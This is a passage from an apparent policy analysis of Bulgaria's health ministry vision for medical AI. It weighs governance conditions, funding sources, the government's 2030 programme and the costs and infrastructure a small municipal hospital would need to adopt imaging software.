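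The gap is smaller for medical devices than for other AI. Unless a country decides otherwise, the AI Act gives market surveillance of AI in a medical device to the authority that already supervises the device. In Bulgaria this is the medicines agency, which can already act against dangerous X-ray software under the device rules. No authority yet has an equivalent role for AI that sorts emergency calls but is not a medical device. The duties for that use begin in December 2027, eight months before the duties for AI in medical devices.

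## Whether Bulgaria can carry the proposal out

In its vision, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health named five conditions for introducing AI nationally: public and political consensus, an adopted road map, secured funding, a communication plan and a council to run the work. As of December 2026, ten months later, there is no public sign that Bulgaria has met any of them. There also appears to be no record of a government adopting, revising or withdrawing the vision.

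The document gives a new minister little to start from. It contains no budget or numerical targets, and its only date is the 2030 horizon.

### The five conditions

Consensus is the hardest condition to check because the ministry does not explain what would count as proof of it. The ministry could start by holding a public consultation on the vision, which would give doctors, nurses and patients a deadline for replying. It opened a consultation in May 2026 on its first national screening programmes for cervical and bowel cancer, according to BTA's *Health Ministry Team Reports Back* (2026).

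The road map would have to turn a long list of uses into a schedule of which tools would go to which hospitals and when. It is unclear who would write it. The council would carry it out, so somebody else would presumably have to draft it.

The council would include a lead government department, several supporting ones, researchers, civil society and "other interested parties". The ministry does not name the lead department or mention hospitals or the NHIF as members, although hospitals would use the tools and the NHIF might have to pay for them. With the ethics council and the "national board" for ethical supervision, Bulgaria could end up with three new bodies and no rule on which can stop a project.

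The ministry describes the communication plan in the most detail. The ministry, the NHIF, the medical association and the media would explain what AI does and does not do, and a crisis plan would cover incidents. The ministry also puts the communication plan first among its recommended first steps, which seems too early. Until there is a road map, no one running the campaign could tell patients whether their own hospital will use AI, which is the question they are most likely to ask.

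Bulgaria has no adopted strategy for AI in health, which is common. In WHO/Europe's latest count, only four of 50 governments had one. Ministers and senior officials from 37 countries discussed the subject in Lisbon in July 2026, Zdrave.net reported, so the number may soon rise.

### A fund without a budget

The ministry suggests a National Fund for Medical AI to pay for pilots, testing and the development of working tools. The fund would favour projects with a clear clinical benefit, a measurable effect and a good chance of lasting after the grant ends. The ministry does not say how large the fund would be, who would choose the projects or whether companies could apply as well as hospitals.

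The money would come from three sources, so that the fund would not depend on any one of them:

- the state budget, especially for tools with a demonstrable return on investment
- three EU programmes: EU4Health, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe
- partnerships with private companies

Each funding source has a drawback. A budget that favours proven returns would suit the later stages better than the first, because a pilot is meant to find out whether a tool brings a return. The three EU programmes run only until 2027, and the EU was still negotiating its next long-term budget in August 2026. The programmes also mostly award money through competitions for specific projects, so they are poorly suited to annual costs. Companies are most likely to pay for tests of products they hope to sell, and the fund would need rules to stop them from influencing the results.

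The plan to move from a pilot to the regions and then the whole country is sensible but slow. Suppose Bulgaria adopts a road map in 2027 and a breast screening pilot enrols women throughout 2028. Researchers would have to wait until the end of 2030 to count the cancers that appear within two years of a negative result, and the regional stage would come after that. A pilot of automated discharge letters could produce useful results within months. If the ministry wants anything in national use by 2030, it should start with tools whose effects can be measured quickly, or let screening projects move to the next stage based on early measures such as the number of cancers found.

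The ministry would publish an annual report on the progress of AI projects, the money spent and the results on "key indicators". The proposal does not name these indicators, and it describes the report only as "expedient". The report would be most useful if it also covered failed projects, since a hospital considering a similar tool would learn at least as much from them as from successful ones.

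### What happened after February 2026

Michail Okoliyski's caretaker team reported on its work at the health ministry on 7 May. BTA's summary mentions free flu vaccines for children under seven, wider screening of newborns and contracts for 100 new clinics in small and outlying settlements. The only digital item is an upgrade of the eHealth app. A caretaker government has little time for long-term plans, so the absence of the vision from the summary does not mean that Okoliyski rejected it.

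Former president Rumen Radev became prime minister after the April election, with Katya Ivkova as health minister. Both have shown an interest in medical technology. In July they met foreign and Bulgarian experts to discuss how leading countries digitalised their health systems, according to the Council of Ministers' *Prime Minister Rumen Radev discusses possibilities for deeper international partnership in healthcare* (2026). In August they discussed a possible centre for robot-assisted orthopaedic surgery, according to the Council of Ministers' *Bulgaria has potentials to become regional innovative medicine center* (2026).

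Ivkova's own digital priorities have been more basic. One is to update the National Health Map, which sets out what care each part of the country needs. The current map dates from 2018, and she wants a digital version that shows needs in real time, according to BTA's *National Health Map Needs Update and Digitalization, Minister Ivkova Says* (2026). She said this would help the state plan services and allocate resources. The new map could also help the state decide where an AI tool would do the most good.

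The other priority is a system for assessing the quality of care, which Ivkova announced on 20 October as part of the upgrade of the NHIS. The system may matter more to medical AI than anything else the government has announced, although Ivkova did not present it as an AI project. It could supply the national quality indicators that Bulgaria lacks and that hospitals need to judge a new tool. Duma reported that hospitals' funding will not depend on the results for now. This gives hospitals less reason to inflate their figures.

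Health workers' pay is likely to compete with software for any new money. On the day Ivkova announced the quality system, young doctors and other health workers were protesting for better pay and conditions. She said proposed rules would pay doctors in state-funded specialist training €1,550, presumably a month.

### AI in the government's programme to 2030

On 12 August 2026 the government adopted a programme covering 20 policy areas, based on the election programme of Radev's party, Progressive Bulgaria, according to Zdrave.net's *МС прие програма за управление на страната с хоризонт до 2030 г* (2026). The health and digital chapters of that programme, the Council of Ministers' *Програма за управление на Република България* (2026) ("Programme for the Governance of the Republic of Bulgaria"), mention AI several times but not the vision, the medical AI fund, the road map or the council.

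The health chapter contains two general aims for AI, both to be written into law between 2026 and 2030. One is to introduce "hospital AI" to reduce bureaucracy for patients and doctors, and the other is to use AI for "transparent, objective and accountable" e-health. The vision's goals also include the phrase "hospital AI", but this is weak evidence that the new government drew on the vision.

The table shows the measures most relevant to medical AI that have a deadline.

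| Measure | Deadline | Possible use for medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using health data to forecast spending and warn of failing hospitals, worsening public health, falling quality and cyberattacks | January 2027 | Planning and supervision |
| Criteria for the quality and effectiveness of treatment, applied with the help of AI | June 2027 | Comparing patients' results, hospitals and the whole system |
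| "Advisory systems" for drug treatment | June 2027 | Clinical decision support |
| A regulatory sandbox for AI | August 2027 | Supervised testing of new products |
| A national legal framework for AI | December 2027 | Clearer supervision and responsibilities |
| An "AI factory", BRAIN++, in Sofia | 2028 | Computing power for training models |

Most of the health measures would help the state monitor costs and hospitals, whereas the vision gives most space to prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Only the advisory systems would clearly support doctors in treating patients, and the Council of Ministers does not specify whether these would use AI or fixed rules. For example, a program can check a prescription against a list of dangerous drug combinations without machine learning.

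The advisory systems will show whether the government still follows the vision's first-do-no-harm rule. The government allows six months, from January to June 2027, to develop them and does not mention a pilot. Such software usually needs a notified body's assessment, so June looks early for a system that doctors could safely use nationwide.

Hospital managers' pay could also affect which tools hospitals buy. The government plans to tie the pay of managers in state hospitals to financial results. A manager paid this way would have good reason to buy software that saves clerical work, but less reason to buy software that finds more cancers at extra cost. The government could correct this by also linking pay or funding to the quality results. Its programme includes linking quality to hospital funding by December 2026, but Ivkova's October statement suggests that this will happen later.

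The digital chapter's sandbox deadline matches the one in the AI Act. The deadline for the legal framework is less helpful, because it falls in the same month that the Act's duties begin for AI that sorts emergency calls. If parliament took all the time available, ambulance centres would have no time to prepare under the Bulgarian law. Neither chapter appears to mention the health data access body that Bulgaria needs by 2029.

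BRAIN++ is meant to serve science, public administration and business. A Bulgarian university could use it to train a language model on medical notes, if the university had lawful access to them. A municipal hospital that wants to buy finished software that reads scans does not need such a computer.

The government also plans a national fund for "deep technologies", including AI and biotechnology, by December 2027. It would be a fund of funds, which puts public money into investment funds to attract private capital. It could finance a Bulgarian company that makes medical software, but it could not easily replace the fund in the vision, because investors expect a profit and a hospital that tests a tool may find only that the tool is not worth buying.

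Whether a plan gets carried out depends on who is responsible, how much money there is, when each step is due and how success will be measured. The new programme is clearly better than the vision on deadlines. The vision refers to a lead department without naming it, and the programme's health chapter does not assign its AI measures to a particular body. Neither gives a sum for medical AI. The vision does not define its "key indicators", and the programme lists expected effects, such as fewer hospital admissions, without specifying how many fewer.

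Money will be tight. The government wants to keep the budget deficit to no more than 3% of GDP and plans stricter control of spending, but gives no yearly targets for 2027 to 2030, according to Economic.bg's *The Government's Economic Program*. The Finance Ministry gave the AI regulatory laboratory low priority, which is a bad sign for a medical fund that would need far more money.

### What a small hospital would need

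In the vision, the ministry makes its most specific promise to hospitals outside the large cities. It proposes targeted funding and infrastructure for regional and municipal hospitals, telemedicine, and national platforms that small municipalities could use on equal terms. It would also monitor "digital inequality" by district and give extra help to the districts furthest behind.

Suppose a municipal hospital wants software that marks suspicious spots on chest CT scans. A radiographer takes the scan, and the scanner sends the images to a digital archive. The archive passes a copy to the program, which may run in the hospital or in the supplier's data centre. The program returns the marked images, and a radiologist examines them and writes the report. If any part of this chain is missing, the software is of little use.

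| What the hospital needs | What the vision offers | What the government's programme adds |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner that works with the software | Targeted funding, with no sum | Equipment for cancer, children's diseases and stroke in more than 50 state and municipal hospitals, due by August 2026 |
| A digital archive and a fast, secure connection | Infrastructure and shared national platforms | Upgrades to the state's communications network, with no specific mention of hospitals |
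| A radiographer on site and a radiologist to read the scan | Telemedicine and remote consultations | Higher pay for work in remote places by January 2027 |
| Money for licences, support and checks every year | Nothing specific | NHIF payment for remote medical services by January 2027, with no mention of software |

Equipment is the easiest of these to provide, because the state can buy it once and EU money often covers such purchases. Some of the new machines may already include AI, as the scanner in Razlog does. But hospitals would still need to check that the software suits their patients and that somebody knows how to use it.

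A hospital's internet connection matters most in an emergency such as a stroke, when the patient loses brain tissue during any wait. A CT scan with 300 images of half a megabyte each takes up 150 megabytes. The hospital could send it in one minute at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, but it would take ten minutes at 2 megabits per second. Running the program inside the hospital avoids this delay, though the hospital must then maintain the computer and install updates.

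Staff are harder to find. The software cannot replace a missing radiologist, because the ministry's rule leaves the final decision with a professional. Somebody must also notice when the software stops working, compare its results with later diagnoses and arrange further tests for patients with suspicious scans. A large hospital may divide these jobs among several departments, but in a small one they could all fall to one overworked doctor.

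### Why running costs weigh more on small hospitals

Many of an AI tool's costs stay the same however many scans a hospital does. The figures below are invented, and are based on a tool that costs €20,000 a year for its basic licence, technical support and checks, plus €1 per scan. In the last row, ten small hospitals share one contract and each pay an extra €2,000 to connect to the tool.

| Who uses the tool | Scans a year | Total yearly cost | Cost per scan |
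|---|---|---|---|
| One large hospital | 40,000 | €60,000 | €1.50 |
| One small hospital | 2,000 | €22,000 | €11.00 |
| Ten small hospitals together | 20,000 | €60,000 | €3.00 |

The small hospital does about eight scans per working day. If the software saved a minute on each, the radiologist would gain about 33 hours a year, and each hour saved would cost roughly €660. The time saved could not justify the purchase, so the hospital would have to show that the software found serious disease earlier or spared patients long journeys.

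Sharing the contract cuts the cost by almost three-quarters, which is the best argument for the vision's national platforms. The government's plan for central purchasing could also help. It wants to hold joint tenders for expensive medicines, devices and equipment for state, municipal and private hospitals, and could ask suppliers to include software. But if every hospital used the same program under one contract, a fault in it would affect them all at once.

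The ministry does not make clear whether its targeted funding would cover yearly costs. Its medical AI fund would pay for pilots, testing and development, all of which end. A small hospital could therefore receive a tool free for a two-year pilot, find it useful and then be unable to afford the third year. To prevent this, the ministry and the NHIF could agree before each pilot who will pay for the tool if the pilot succeeds. Vigenin wants regular funding from the national budget for such technology, which would suit these costs better than one-off grants.

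### What telemedicine could and could not solve

Telemedicine could help hospitals that cannot recruit a radiologist, since a specialist in Sofia or Pleven could read their scans. This could work without AI, and some hospitals might do better to buy telemedicine first.

But the university hospital would need enough radiologists to read the extra scans. If ten small hospitals each sent eight scans a day, and each scan took ten minutes to read, the work would take more than 13 hours a day, or about two full-time doctors. AI could put the most urgent scans first, but radiologists would still have to read the rest. Without extra staff, scans would wait at the university hospital instead of at the small ones.

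Payment has been another obstacle, and the government's programme may do more than the vision to remove it. The government wants the NHIF to pay for remote medical services and visits by mobile teams. It also wants to let hospitals carry out diagnostic tests and consultations without admitting the patient. If parliament passes the necessary changes, a municipal hospital could scan a patient, get a remote opinion and send the patient home the same day. That would make an imaging tool more useful, because the hospital would no longer need to keep the patient for two days to be paid.

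It is also uncertain which small hospitals will still treat acute illness in a few years. Focus reported that the government's programme does not make clear whether some hospitals will close, merge or be privatised. By June 2027, the government plans to study public opinion on turning inefficient acute hospitals into centres for recovery, long-term treatment and palliative care. The new health map is due the same month.

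The ministry would do well to wait for the map before choosing hospitals for long contracts. Meanwhile, it could list each municipal hospital's scanners, archives, connections and radiologists. The list would cost little, and it would be useful even if the government never adopts the vision, because it would show which hospitals could use an imaging tool now and which need a radiologist first.
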